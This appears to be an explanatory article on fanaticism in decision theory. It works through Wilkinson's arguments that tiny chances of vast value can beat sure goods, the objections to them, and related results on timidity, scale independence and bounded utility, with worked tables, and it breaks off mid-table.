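# Gambles that raise expected value while almost certainly yielding nothing: Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism and Bottomley and Williamson's reply

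## The gamble, expected value and the thesis called fanaticism

In decision theory and ethics, fanaticism is the thesis that even the tiniest chance of a good can be better than a modest good for certain, provided the first good is large enough. The thesis follows from the most common rule for choosing under risk, which is to weight the value of each possible result by its probability and take the option with the highest total. Most philosophers who have discussed the thesis treat it as a problem for that rule. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), published in *Ethics* in 2022, defended the thesis without assuming the rule. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson replied in the same journal in 2025. The question matters for charity, public policy and the prevention of catastrophes, where one option often does a known amount of good and another has a very small chance of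 doing vastly more.

### Fifty thousand trades

In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen uses a case from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023). A person has one year left to live. The devil offers to swap that year for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. The person accepts. The devil then offers a ticket for a hundred years, which works with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each later ticket promises ten times as many years as the one before and has 0.999 times its chance of working. After an hour and 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is below one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

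To find the expected years on a ticket, multiply the years it promises by the chance that it works.

| Trades made | Years if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 | 9.9 × 10⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 | 4.5 × 10⁹⁹⁹⁵ |
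| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

Each trade multiplies the expected years by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99, so someone who ranks tickets by expected years always prefers the next one and never has reason to stop. Each trade also turns 0.1% of the remaining chance of survival into a chance of immediate death, and no later trade reverses this. The first trade adds 0.001 to the probability of immediate death, the second adds 0.000999, and so on. After ten trades, the person has a better than 99% chance of living ten billion years and could stop there. After 693 trades, death is more likely than not.

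The devil also offers more years than he needs to. When a trade cuts the chance by 0.1%, the number of years has to rise by only slightly more than 0.1% to keep the expected years the same. If he added only 1% to the payoff each time, every trade would still raise the expected years, and the same person would still end up with one chance in 10²¹.

### Prospects, expected value and expected utility

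A prospect (many authors say "lottery") is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. A donation that certainly saves one life is a prospect, and so is a donation with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. The expected value of a prospect is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If each life saved counts as 1, the safe donation has an expected value of 1 and the risky one has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10. Expected value theory is the view that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher.

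Kosonen extends the series with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, both of which also have an expected value of 10. If expected value alone determines how good a gamble is, all the gambles in the series are equally good, and all are better than saving one person for certain. Someone who is content to take the 1% chance may well be reluctant to take the last one.

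A familiar defence of expected value appeals to the long run. If an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, the average result per choice will almost certainly settle close to the expected value. With a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts make at least one success very probable. With a 10⁻²⁶ chance, an agent would need around 10²⁶ attempts. The philosopher Bradley Monton therefore objects that people live only once, and too briefly for such averages to matter to them. Wilkinson grants that this objection has force when people choose for their own sake, but replies that how well the whole world goes depends on countless agents, so a policy can produce good results across all of them even if any one agent is unlikely ever to succeed. To reach 10²⁶ attempts, eight billion people would each have to take the gamble about ten thousand trillion times. Wilkinson suggests that the universe plausibly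 contains infinitely many decision-makers, but concedes that the reply is not decisive.

Expected utility theory first converts each outcome's value into a utility, using a function that rises with value, and then takes the expectation of the utilities. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. One life for certain has a utility of 1. The 1% chance of saving 1,000 has an expected utility of 0.01 × 31.6, or about 0.32, so this agent saves the one life. On a common reading, the curve represents how much value the agent will give up to avoid risk, so the agent need not think that the thousandth life matters less than the first.

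A utility scale is unbounded if it has no finite upper limit, so for any outcome, another can be any number of times better. The square root is unbounded because, although it grows slowly, it eventually exceeds every number. A bounded scale has a finite upper limit. If saving x lives has utility x/(x + 1,000), then saving 1,000 lives has utility 0.5, saving a million has utility of about 0.999, and no number of lives has a utility of 1.

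Whether value has a ceiling depends on one's theory of what makes outcomes better. Wilkinson assumes totalism, the view that an outcome's value is the sum of the value in all lives, with no upper limit. If each happy life is worth 1, another such life adds 1 to a world's value whether the world already has ten of them or a billion. Rejecting totalism does little to avoid the problem. If the average matters instead of the total, one sufficiently long life of bliss can still raise a population's average above any given number, so the same gambles arise with longer lives instead of more lives. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about views that give priority to the badly off or attach weight to equality, since neither feature puts a ceiling on value by itself.

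### From unbounded value to fanaticism

Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value is unbounded, and Beckstead and Thomas give the short derivation in a footnote. For any sure good of value v and any probability ε above zero, some outcome has a value V greater than v/ε. A chance ε of that outcome has expected value ε × V, which is greater than v, so under expected value theory the chance is better than the sure good. For a sure good of 1 and a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, any prize worth more than 10¹⁰⁰ is enough. If instead no outcome can be worth more than some maximum M, a chance smaller than v/M always has an expected value below v, whatever the prize.

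The same lines hold for expected utility theory with "utility" in place of "value" throughout, so ordinary risk aversion does not avoid fanaticism. The agent with the square-root function turns down the 1% chance of saving 1,000 people but would take a 1% chance of saving a million, which has an expected utility of 10. To give up one sure life for a prize with probability ε, this agent needs the prize to be more than 1/ε² lives, while the expected value maximiser needs more than 1/ε. At a probability of 10⁻²⁶, the threshold is 10⁵² lives instead of 10²⁶, which is much larger but still finite.

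An agent with the capped function x/(x + 1,000) chooses differently. Saving one life for certain has a utility of about 0.000999. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected utility of 0.005, so the agent takes it. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 has an expected utility of about 0.00091, so the agent refuses it. Once the chance falls below 1 in 1,001, no prize, however large, can beat saving one life for certain. So an agent can accept some quite long odds and still reject fanaticism. How long the odds can be depends on how high the cap is, and Kosonen points out that with a very high cap some of the agent's choices will still look fanatical.

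If the devil makes this agent the same offers, with years in place of lives, the agent stops trading after six. It keeps a ticket for a million years at probability 0.994 and declines one for ten million years at 0.993. That looks much more sensible than dying the same night, but the agent has turned down a chance at nine million extra years to avoid a drop of one-tenth of a percent in the odds. The value of a million years is already within 0.1% of the ceiling, so the agent would turn down any larger payoff at those lower odds for very nearly the same reason. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this feature timid.

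Almost everyone in the debate accepts a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance, on which a prospect is always better than one it stochastically dominates. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. In Kosonen's example, the first prospect has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of saving three, while the second has a 50% chance of saving one life and a 50% chance of saving two. Both are certain to save at least one and have a 50% chance of saving at least two, but only the first could save three, so it dominates the second. Wilkinson observes that anyone who denies the principle has to hold either that swapping an outcome for a better one can fail to improve a prospect, or that something besides values and probabilities matters.

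Stochastic dominance alone does not settle the choice between a safe option and a long shot. The safe option has the higher chance of saving at least one life, and the long shot has the higher chance of saving at least a million, so neither dominates. An argument for fanaticism that starts from dominance needs another premise.

### Wilkinson's definition and Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson states the thesis using two prospects:

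- L-risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise.
- L-safe: value v with probability 1.

Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough to make L-risky better than L-safe, whichever scale represents the values.

Fanaticism fixes the sure good and the probability first, and the size of the prize may depend on both. So a fanatic need not hold that a particular prize, say 10³⁰ lives, is worth pursuing at every probability, however small. For any fixed prize, there can be a chance too small to justify giving up the sure good. Fanaticism rules out there being a sure good and a chance for which no prize is large enough. Kosonen describes a good outcome called Utopia and a better one called Mega Utopia. However good Utopia is, and however slim the chance, it is better to give up a guaranteed Utopia for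 that chance of Mega Utopia, as long as Mega Utopia is good enough.

The closing phrase about scales makes the thesis stronger than it looks. Numbers for value work like temperatures, where the zero point and the size of a degree are set by convention. The outcome labelled 0 may contain billions of happy lives or terrible suffering, since only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes matter. So the thesis covers a gamble between a flourishing world, a slightly better one and an enormously better one, as well as a gamble between saving nobody, one person and vastly many people.

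Wilkinson's main illustration is Dyson's Wager, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first will spend it on bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. (The certainty is a simplification, but the price is roughly realistic. Wilkinson cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation produces a benefit comparable to saving a child's life for about $1,690.) The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future of the universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, such computers could run blissful minds indefinitely. The donation therefore has a minute probability of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Wilkinson considers a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, a number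 larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Under expected value theory combined with totalism, the research is the better choice, even if the bednets would save a billion people instead of one. In that case, a donor who chose the research would let a billion people die, almost certainly for no benefit.

The prize in the wager is infinite, while the definition mentions only finite values, but stochastic dominance connects the two. If L-risky is better than saving one life for some finite V, then the same chance of infinitely many blissful lives is better still, because it improves the good outcome without changing the probabilities. Anyone who finds infinite value incoherent can use a sufficiently large finite number of lives instead, and the difficulty is the same.

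### The St Petersburg gamble and the origins of the worry

A gamble can also have an infinite expected value without having any infinite prize. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads, and wins a prize worth 2ⁿ if that happens on flip n. The chance of stopping at flip n is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible stopping point adds exactly 1 to the expected value:

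½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

If the game ended after at most 100 flips, its expected value would be 100. With a limit of a million flips, it would be a million. Without a limit, it is infinite. An expected value maximiser would therefore give up any finite sum to play once, even though the chance of winning 4 or less is three in four and every possible prize is finite. The game causes trouble for fanatics too, including those who reject expected value theory.

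According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of the gamble in a letter of 1713. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer proposed that the usefulness of money either stops growing at some point or grows more slowly than the amount, for instance as its square root, which would make the game worth about three coins. Daniel Bernoulli published a similar view, using logarithms, in 1738. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that slower growth does not solve the problem if utility has no ceiling, because one can raise the prizes until their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum diverges again. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded, as it is in the capped function above.

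In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal's wager held that any chance of eternal salvation is worth a finite sacrifice. The word "fanaticism" in its present sense seems to start with Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*. Bostrom worried that, under one rule for infinite goods, a minuscule increase in the probability of an infinite good would justify laying waste to a million human species. In 2009 Bostrom had also published Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. Beckstead's (2013) dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that what matters most, in expectation, is how the coming millions and billions of years go. Beckstead nevertheless treated even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject any moral theory that implies it. The dissertation kept "fanaticism" for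 infinite prizes and used "recklessness" for something close to Wilkinson's finite thesis, and Beckstead and Thomas still prefer "recklessness".

Before Wilkinson, few people defended fanatical choices. Pascal and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Alan Hájek did, but Wilkinson notes that even they mostly accepted such choices because expected value theory requires them. This is a weak argument, since an opponent can take the same gambles as proof that the theory is false.

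### The objection that fanaticism is absurd

Many people think fanaticism is so absurd that no further argument is needed to reject it. Wilkinson suspects that this objection persuades more people than any other, and admits to sharing the intuition behind it ("Surely not, says my own intuition"), but replies that intuitions about small probabilities are too unreliable to justify rejecting fanaticism.

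Psychologists have found that people commit the gambler's fallacy, neglect base rates, and overestimate the chance of events that come easily to mind. People also often disregard the size of small probabilities. Brandon Garrett, Gregory Mitchell and Nicholas Scurich found that jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000. Gurmankin and Baron asked people about an operation that does lasting damage to one patient in a hundred, and many rated it just as good as a perfectly safe one. In an experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, subjects would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. A 1% chance is not even very small, and treating it as zero is clearly a mistake. Wilkinson concludes that our intuitive aversion to fanatical choices deserves little weight, because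 it may well be the same mistake.

This weakens the objection. Someone who rounds 1% down to zero will certainly round 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ down to zero, and will feel that the long shot is worthless whether or not it is, so that feeling is poor evidence against fanaticism. But the experiments don't count in favour of taking the long shot either. The smallest probability in them is one in a million, which is 10⁹⁴ times larger than the one in Dyson's Wager, and a habit that is foolish at 1% could still give the right answer at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

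Some people who recoil are also probably not rounding a small probability down to zero. A reader of the devil's trades can work through the table, understand that the final ticket carries about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ expected years, and still think it the worst ticket. Such a reader judges that no payoff justifies accepting a practical certainty of immediate death, and the examples of the jurors and the insurance buyers have no obvious bearing on that judgment.

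The reply would also discredit Wilkinson's own first argument for fanaticism, which rests on the intuition that a very slightly lower chance of success is always worth accepting for a large enough increase in the prize. Most people will probably agree readily when the chance is close to 1. But the argument needs the intuition to hold at every probability, including one in a billion and one in 10⁵⁰, where, judging by the psychology, nobody's intuitions deserve much trust.

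## Wilkinson's first arguments: small trades, and consistency between low and high stakes

Wilkinson argues, in *In defence of fanaticism*, that every way of rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are harder to believe than fanaticism itself, so "the cure is worse than the disease". Wilkinson does not try to show that every other view contradicts itself; an agent with a capped utility function, for example, has consistent preferences and is not a fanatic. Because the argument rests on comparing how believable the consequences are, a reader can accept each step of the reasoning, weigh the consequences differently, and still turn down the long shot.

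Wilkinson gives four arguments for fanaticism, none of which relies on expected value theory. All four rely on totalism, stochastic dominance and transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), but not on the assumption that every pair of prospects can be compared. Each argument adds a further principle that is weaker than expected value theory. If the arguments succeed, fanaticism is no longer a reason to reject expected value theory, and Wilkinson concludes that the theory is more plausible because it implies fanaticism. Wilkinson orders the arguments from least to most compelling, and this section covers the first two.

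### The continuum argument

The continuum argument, which Wilkinson credits to Beckstead, begins with saving one stranger's life for certain. A 0.999999 chance of saving 10¹⁰ people seems better, since the added risk is one in a million and the gain is enormous. Cutting the chance by another millionth and raising the number of people to 10 to the power 10¹⁰ seems better again, and if it doesn't, some larger number would surely be enough. After enough of these trades, the chance of saving anyone is as small as one likes.

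Besides transitivity, the argument needs a premise that Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs. Under this premise, there is some number r below 1 such that, for any value v and probability p, a large enough multiple of v with probability r × p is better than v with probability p, where both prospects otherwise yield 0. This means the probability of any prize can be cut by some fixed proportion, and a large enough increase in the prize will more than make up for it.

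Fanaticism then follows for any sure good v and any probability ε above zero:

1. By Minimal Tradeoffs, some prize V₁ with probability r is better than v for certain. Some larger prize V₂ with probability r² is better than V₁ with probability r, and so on.
2. Because r is below 1, its powers shrink towards zero, so after some number n of trades rⁿ is smaller than ε.
3. By transitivity, Vₙ with probability rⁿ is better than v for certain.
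4. By stochastic dominance, Vₙ with probability ε is better still, because it has a higher chance of the same prize.

If r is 0.999999 and ε is the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ of Dyson's Wager, the series takes about 230 million trades.

Minimal Tradeoffs is a modest premise. The argument would work just as well, though it would take more steps, if a larger prize could make up for a cut in probability of at most one part in 10⁵⁰. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, states the argument with the broader premise that a large enough prize can make up for any tiny decrease in probability.

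But the premise is less minimal than its name suggests, because the same r has to work at every stage. Suppose instead that each prospect were merely worse than some less probable one. A series of improvements could then have probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and so on, which never fall as low as one half, let alone 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. The agent with the capped utility function x/(x + 1,000) trades in roughly this way. It will give up a certainty of saving 1,000 lives for any chance above one half of a large enough prize. If it is giving up a chance of saving a million lives, it will accept a cut in probability of just under 0.1%, and for a billion lives, just under one in a million. The agent will always accept some cut, but the largest it will accept shrinks towards zero as the number of lives grows, so no single r works at every stage.

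Within expected utility theory, Minimal Tradeoffs holds exactly when utility is unbounded. Each trade that the premise guarantees must multiply the utility of the prize by more than 1/r, and repeated multiplication by a fixed number above 1 eventually exceeds any bound. Conversely, if utility is unbounded, some prize always has more than 1/r times the utility of the present one. Since an expected utility maximiser is a fanatic under exactly the same condition, the premise and the conclusion are equivalent within the theory. An economist who thinks that rational utility is bounded has therefore already rejected Minimal Tradeoffs. The argument shows what that rejection involves, which may be uncomfortable, but it provides no independent reason to give up the bound.

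Wilkinson concedes much of this, and sees "no obvious problems" with denying Minimal Tradeoffs apart from the clash with intuition. Perhaps there is a probability, possibly vague or unknown, below which no prize can make up for the lost chance. Someone could find that a little odd but still easier to believe than fanaticism.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas use the same kind of series to prove that every theory of the value of prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive, a result that favours neither side. Recklessness is very nearly Wilkinson's fanaticism. On a non-transitive theory, some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

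A standard of closeness is any rule for when two positive probabilities count as close together, such as "within 0.1% of each other". A theory is timid if, however strict the standard, there are a payoff x and two close probabilities such that no finite payoff at the lower probability is better than x at the higher one. So under a timid theory, a slight loss of probability can outweigh any finite increase in payoff, however strictly we define "slight".

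The proof is short. If a theory is not timid, then on some standard of closeness a larger payoff can always make up for a slight loss of probability. Finitely many slight losses lead from certainty to any positive probability. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the long shot at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless. This series can always get past one half, though the one in the example above might not, because once the probability is close to one half, one slight reduction takes it to exactly one half and another takes it below. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, says that the step from rejecting timidity to fanaticism "is just math", and that an agent with consistent preferences has to accept one of two implausible views.

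In a *Summary* of the paper, Francis gives an everyday example of timidity: someone who stays at home and runs out of toilet paper to avoid the small risk of being killed by a car on the way to the shops. An agent who is timid in the technical sense may still walk to the shops every day and take most gambles that other people take. The agent with the capped function accepts some fairly long odds, but would rather have a 10% chance of saving 99,000 people than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large.

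Beckstead and Thomas have a case that rules out defending that last preference on the ground that 99,000 lives are a great deal to put at additional risk. Suppose a timid theory ranks P, a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people, at least as high as a 0.099 chance of saving any number. In P, a winning raffle ticket sets off the rescue. The rescue is then changed so that it saves ten times as many people if it succeeds, but has a 1% chance of failing, in which case it saves 999 people instead of 1,000. This change is repeated a thousand times.

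| Prospect | Saved with probability 0.099 | Saved with probability 0.001 | Saved otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| P₁ | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| P₂ | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| P₁₀₀₀ | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 | 0 |

Each change multiplies the number saved by ten in 99% of the winning cases and loses a single life in the other 1%. If every change is an improvement, P₁₀₀₀ is better than P by transitivity. But P₁₀₀₀ is a 0.099 chance of saving a vast number of people, and the timid theory ranks P at least as high. So anyone who holds the theory and keeps transitivity has to say that at least one of the thousand changes is not an improvement.

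The capped agent is not timid about this pair (its own sticking point, as above, is 99,000 lives), but it still rejects the seventh change. By then the rescue saves a billion people, and the utility of saving that many is already within a millionth of the ceiling. Raising the number to ten billion adds about 9 × 10⁻⁸ to the agent's expected utility, while losing one life in the case of failure subtracts about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The agent therefore gives up a 9.9% chance of saving nine billion more people in order to keep a 0.1% chance of saving one more. This choice is much harder to explain as a sensible dislike of risk than the refusal of the devil's seventh ticket, because almost nothing is at risk.

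Timidity can also affect choices that involve no small probabilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the outcome depends on a fair coin. Option A gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the upper limit on value, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years, and A is better on a timid view.

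Giving up transitivity would avoid both timidity and recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas say only that they are not inclined towards this option, and leave it largely to others, chiefly the philosopher Larry Temkin. Wilkinson adds that the most compelling arguments against transitivity depend on there being several kinds of value, whereas totalism has only one. It is also hard to find a natural place to stop making the trades. In many similar series, which trade the quality of a life against its length, one can suspect that quality changes in kind somewhere along the way, but probability is a quantity with no natural line between "high" and "low".

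Schwitzgebel (2024) gives a more radical response in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, which he wrote after reading Beckstead and Thomas. He argues that formal decision theory is a tool people may sometimes decline to use without being irrational, and that any paradox it leads to counts against the tool. This is a fair reminder that nobody has to run their life on a complete ranking of prospects. But the person on the deathbed still has to answer the devil, and the early tickets promise ten years and a hundred years, which are not huge values. Unless that person takes all 50,000 trades, at some point they will refuse ten times as many years to avoid losing 0.1% of their current chance. They will then be acting as a timid agent does, but without a theory to determine where to stop.

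### From equal treatment of stakes to a cut-off in probability

Wilkinson's second argument relies less on intuitions about particular trades and more on a requirement of consistency. Scale independence holds that if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose the choice is between a sure value of 1 and a 0.9 chance of 2. Wilkinson takes no view on which is better, but the answer should be the same for a sure 2 and a 0.9 chance of 4, since the two choices have the same structure. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Wilkinson cites, endorsed a similar principle as "a certain measure of consistency".

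Suppose fanaticism is false. Then for some good v and some probability ε, a gamble that wins a prize with probability ε is never better than getting v for certain, however large the prize. The argument then has two stages.

**No prize at ε beats any sure good, however small.** If some prize at ε did beat a smaller sure good, say one thousandth of v, then by scale independence a prize 1,000 times larger at ε would beat v itself, which contradicts the starting assumption. So an agent who will not give up 1,000 lives for any prize at odds of one in a billion must also refuse to give up one life, or even one pleasant minute, for any prize at those odds.

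**Somewhere between 1 and ε, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny drop in probability.** Take a sequence of probabilities from 1 down to ε, with neighbours as close together as you like. Suppose that at each probability, some prize is beaten by some prize at the next probability down. By scale independence, every prize at that probability is then beaten by some prize at the next, because the pair can be scaled up or down to fit. An agent could start with a sure good and move down the sequence, improving the prospect at each step, until some prize at ε beat the sure good. The first stage has already ruled that out. So there must be two neighbouring probabilities where no prize at the lower one beats any prize at the higher one, even if the prize at the lower probability is astronomical and the other is trivial. These two probabilities may differ by less than a trillionth.

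The same assumptions yield a single fixed cut-off between the probabilities at which some prize beats a sure good of 1 and those at which none does. By stochastic dominance, every probability in the first group is higher than every probability in the second. If some prize at a probability below the cut-off beat some prize at a probability above it, scaling both until theLATTER beat a sure 1 would make the former beat it too, which contradicts how the groups were defined. So no prize below the cut-off beats any prize above it. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity. In their example, 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability a trillionth of a percent below the threshold are no better than a single life at a probability two trillionths of a percent greater.

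To bring out how strange this is, Wilkinson compares four prospects, here with letters for names:

| Prospect | Prize | Probability of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | nothing | 1 |
| B | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ | just below the cut-off |
| C | a minute benefit | just above the cut-off |
| D | 10 to the power 10¹⁰ | just above the cut-off |

D is the best of the four and A is the worst, but B is no better than C. B's probability is only slightly lower than D's, so we would expect the two to be almost equally good. C is hardly better than nothing. Yet an agent who starts with D and has to lose something must think it no worse to lose almost the entire prize (ending up with C) than to lose that small amount of probability (ending up with B). Wilkinson finds this at least as absurd as violating scale independence.

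The cut-off is also hard to apply in practice. A difference in the last decimal place can determine which side of it a gamble falls on, but people's evidence rarely fixes a probability that precisely. Someone who knows only that the chance is near the cut-off cannot tell whether their gamble is like B or like D.

A critic might answer that fanatics are just as sensitive to small changes in probability near zero. For them, even the smallest chance of a large enough prize can outweigh a sure good, but at zero probability no prize can. Wilkinson replies that going from no chance to some chance is a change of kind, whereas crossing the cut-off is only a change of degree. Wilkinson also points out that fanatics never need unlimited precision, because for a prize of any given size there is generally some probability small enough to ignore.

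That second point is correct, though in practice it may not help fanatics much. An expected value maximiser who weighs one sure life against 10³⁰ possible ones has to know whether the chance is above or below 10⁻³⁰. Nobody can tell from the evidence about positronium computers whether the chance is 10⁻²⁹ or 10⁻³¹. So both sides need more precision than people have. The non-fanatic needs unlimited precision, but only near one cut-off, while the fanatic needs finite precision wherever the prizes are enormous.

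Different views opposed to fanaticism conflict with different parts of the argument. People who ignore all chances below a fixed level, as the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed, can keep scale independence but have to accept the cut-off. The capped agent has no cut-off of this kind but violates scale independence. It prefers a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one for certain. When the stakes are multiplied by 1,000, it prefers saving 1,000 people for certain, with a utility of 0.5, to a 1% chance of saving a million, with an expected utility of about 0.01.

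### How much can scale independence carry?

Wilkinson gives two reasons for accepting scale independence. The first is that every unit of value is by definition worth the same, whereas a second million dollars may do its owner less good than the first. Under totalism, doubling the values in a prospect amounts to adding a copy of each outcome's contents. If the copies are worth as much as the originals, it is hard to see why adding them to two prospects should reverse their ranking.

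The other reason is that totalism has no privileged unit of value, since the size of a unit is only a convention. If an agent's ranking changes with the size of the stakes, the agent must therefore be responding to something about the outcomes that the theory of value does not include. Wilkinson calls this "double-dipping" into facts about value.

Suppose an expected utility maximiser's utility u rises with value, and set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. For values of zero and above, this agent satisfies scale independence only if u is a power of value, such as v itself, the square root of v, or v². The agent is indifferent between v for certain and a chance p of a larger value w when p = u(v)/u(w). Scale independence requires the agent to remain indifferent when both values are multiplied by k, so u(kv)/u(kw) must equal u(v)/u(w) for every k. It follows that u(kv) = u(k) × u(v), and powers are the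 only increasing functions with this property. All such powers satisfy scale independence, because multiplying every value by k multiplies every expected utility by the same number and so preserves their order. Losses need separate treatment.

All of these power functions are unbounded, so every expected utility maximiser who satisfies scale independence is a fanatic, just as Wilkinson's argument implies. But the converse fails. Many fanatics violate scale independence too. Take the utility function log(1 + v), using natural logarithms, and compare a sure good with a half chance of three times as much:

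| Sure good | Its utility | Gamble | Expected utility of the gamble | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | half chance of 0.3 | 0.131 | the gamble |
| 1 | 0.693 | half chance of 3 | 0.693 | neither |
| 10 | 2.398 | half chance of 30 | 1.717 | the sure good |

A sure good of 1 and a half chance of 3 are exactly equal, since half of log 4 is log 2. If both goods are ten times larger, the sure good is clearly better. A half chance would have to offer 120, rather than 30, to match a sure 10.

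This agent is still a fanatic, because the logarithm has no upper limit. It will give up a sure 1 for a chance ε of any prize greater than 2^(1/ε) − 1. With a chance of 1%, the prize has to exceed about 1.3 × 10³⁰. With a chance of 10⁻²⁶, the threshold has about 3 × 10²⁵ digits, but fanaticism requires only that it be finite.

Wilkinson's derivation remains valid despite the example. Anyone who accepts scale independence, transitivity and stochastic dominance, and who rejects the cut-off, still has to be a fanatic. But the example changes how the drawbacks of fanaticism compare with those of avoiding it, and Wilkinson's case rests on that comparison. Violating scale independence seemed to be a drawback of avoiding fanaticism. Within expected utility theory, though, nearly everyone violates it, fanatic or not, unless their utility is a power of value. The capped function and the logarithm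 both violate it, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other, and anyone who rejects the capped function for violating it must also be willing to give up the logarithm.

Wilkinson's reasons for scale independence also don't closely match the principle. The agent with the logarithmic function can agree that every life adds the same value to the world, because its curve represents an attitude to risk. If such a curve were a mistake about value, the agent with the square-root function would be equally mistaken, even though it satisfies scale independence.

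A different problem with the point about units is that it proves more than scale independence. Totalism, as Wilkinson describes it, supplies no privileged zero either. If caring about the unit is double-dipping, then caring about where zero lies should be too, and adding the same amount to every outcome should not change a ranking any more than multiplying does. The square-root agent fails this test. It is indifferent between a sure 1 and a half chance of 4, but if we add 100 to every outcome, it prefers an even chance of 100 or 104 to a sure 101. Of all the power functions, only the linear one passes both tests, and an agent with that utility function maximises expected value. So for anyone who already accepts expected utility theory, the reasoning leads to expected value theory, which the argument was supposed to do without.

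A totalist could reply that value has a natural zero and a natural unit, perhaps an empty world and one happy life. The "1" in log(1 + v) would then have a definite meaning. Wilkinson considers a version of totalism with such a scale and objects that it is less parsimonious and that there seems to be no other reason to accept it. This objection is reasonable, but much milder than calling the view absurd.

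These results apply only within expected utility theory, so they do not cover Bottomley and Williamson (2024), who use their own theory of risk in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*. They also do not help people who simply ignore small probabilities. These people usually keep scale independence, and are left with a threshold at which a tiny difference in probability matters more than any number of lives. The argument is much weaker against a bounded utility function, because many fanatics face the same objection.

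## Wilkinson's later arguments: ancient Egypt and events no one can affect

The two arguments Wilkinson finds most compelling concern events the person choosing cannot affect, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Those events seem obviously irrelevant to whether a donor today should buy bednets or fund positronium research. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must treat them as relevant.

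### From average welfare to bounded utility

The Egyptology objection comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different people in them. Wilkinson traces it to a 1981 article by Jefferson McMahan, though philosophers often credit Derek Parfit, who used it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Its target was averageism, the view that an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose a couple could have a child with a lifetime welfare of 50. On this view, the child makes the world better if the average over all other lives is 40, but worse if it is 60. The couple would therefore have a reason to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which is absurd. Totalism avoids this implication because the child adds 50 to total welfare whatever the average is.

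Wilkinson extends the objection to choices under risk with a principle called Background Independence. Under this principle, if one prospect is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same amount of value to every outcome of both.

An agent with a bounded utility function can easily violate this. Suppose the agent's utility is v/(1 + v), where v is the total value of the world, past included. If the past was worth 0, the agent prefers a sure 1, which has a utility of 0.5, to a 0.001 chance of a prize, which has an expected utility below 0.001 however large the prize. If the past was worth 999,999, the sure 1 raises utility by about 10⁻¹², because the total is already close to the upper limit. A 0.001 chance of a vast prize raises expected utility by almost 10⁻⁹, about a thousand times as much, so the agent prefers the gamble.

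| Value of the unaffected past | Prize needed for a 0.001 chance to beat a sure 1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | no prize is enough |
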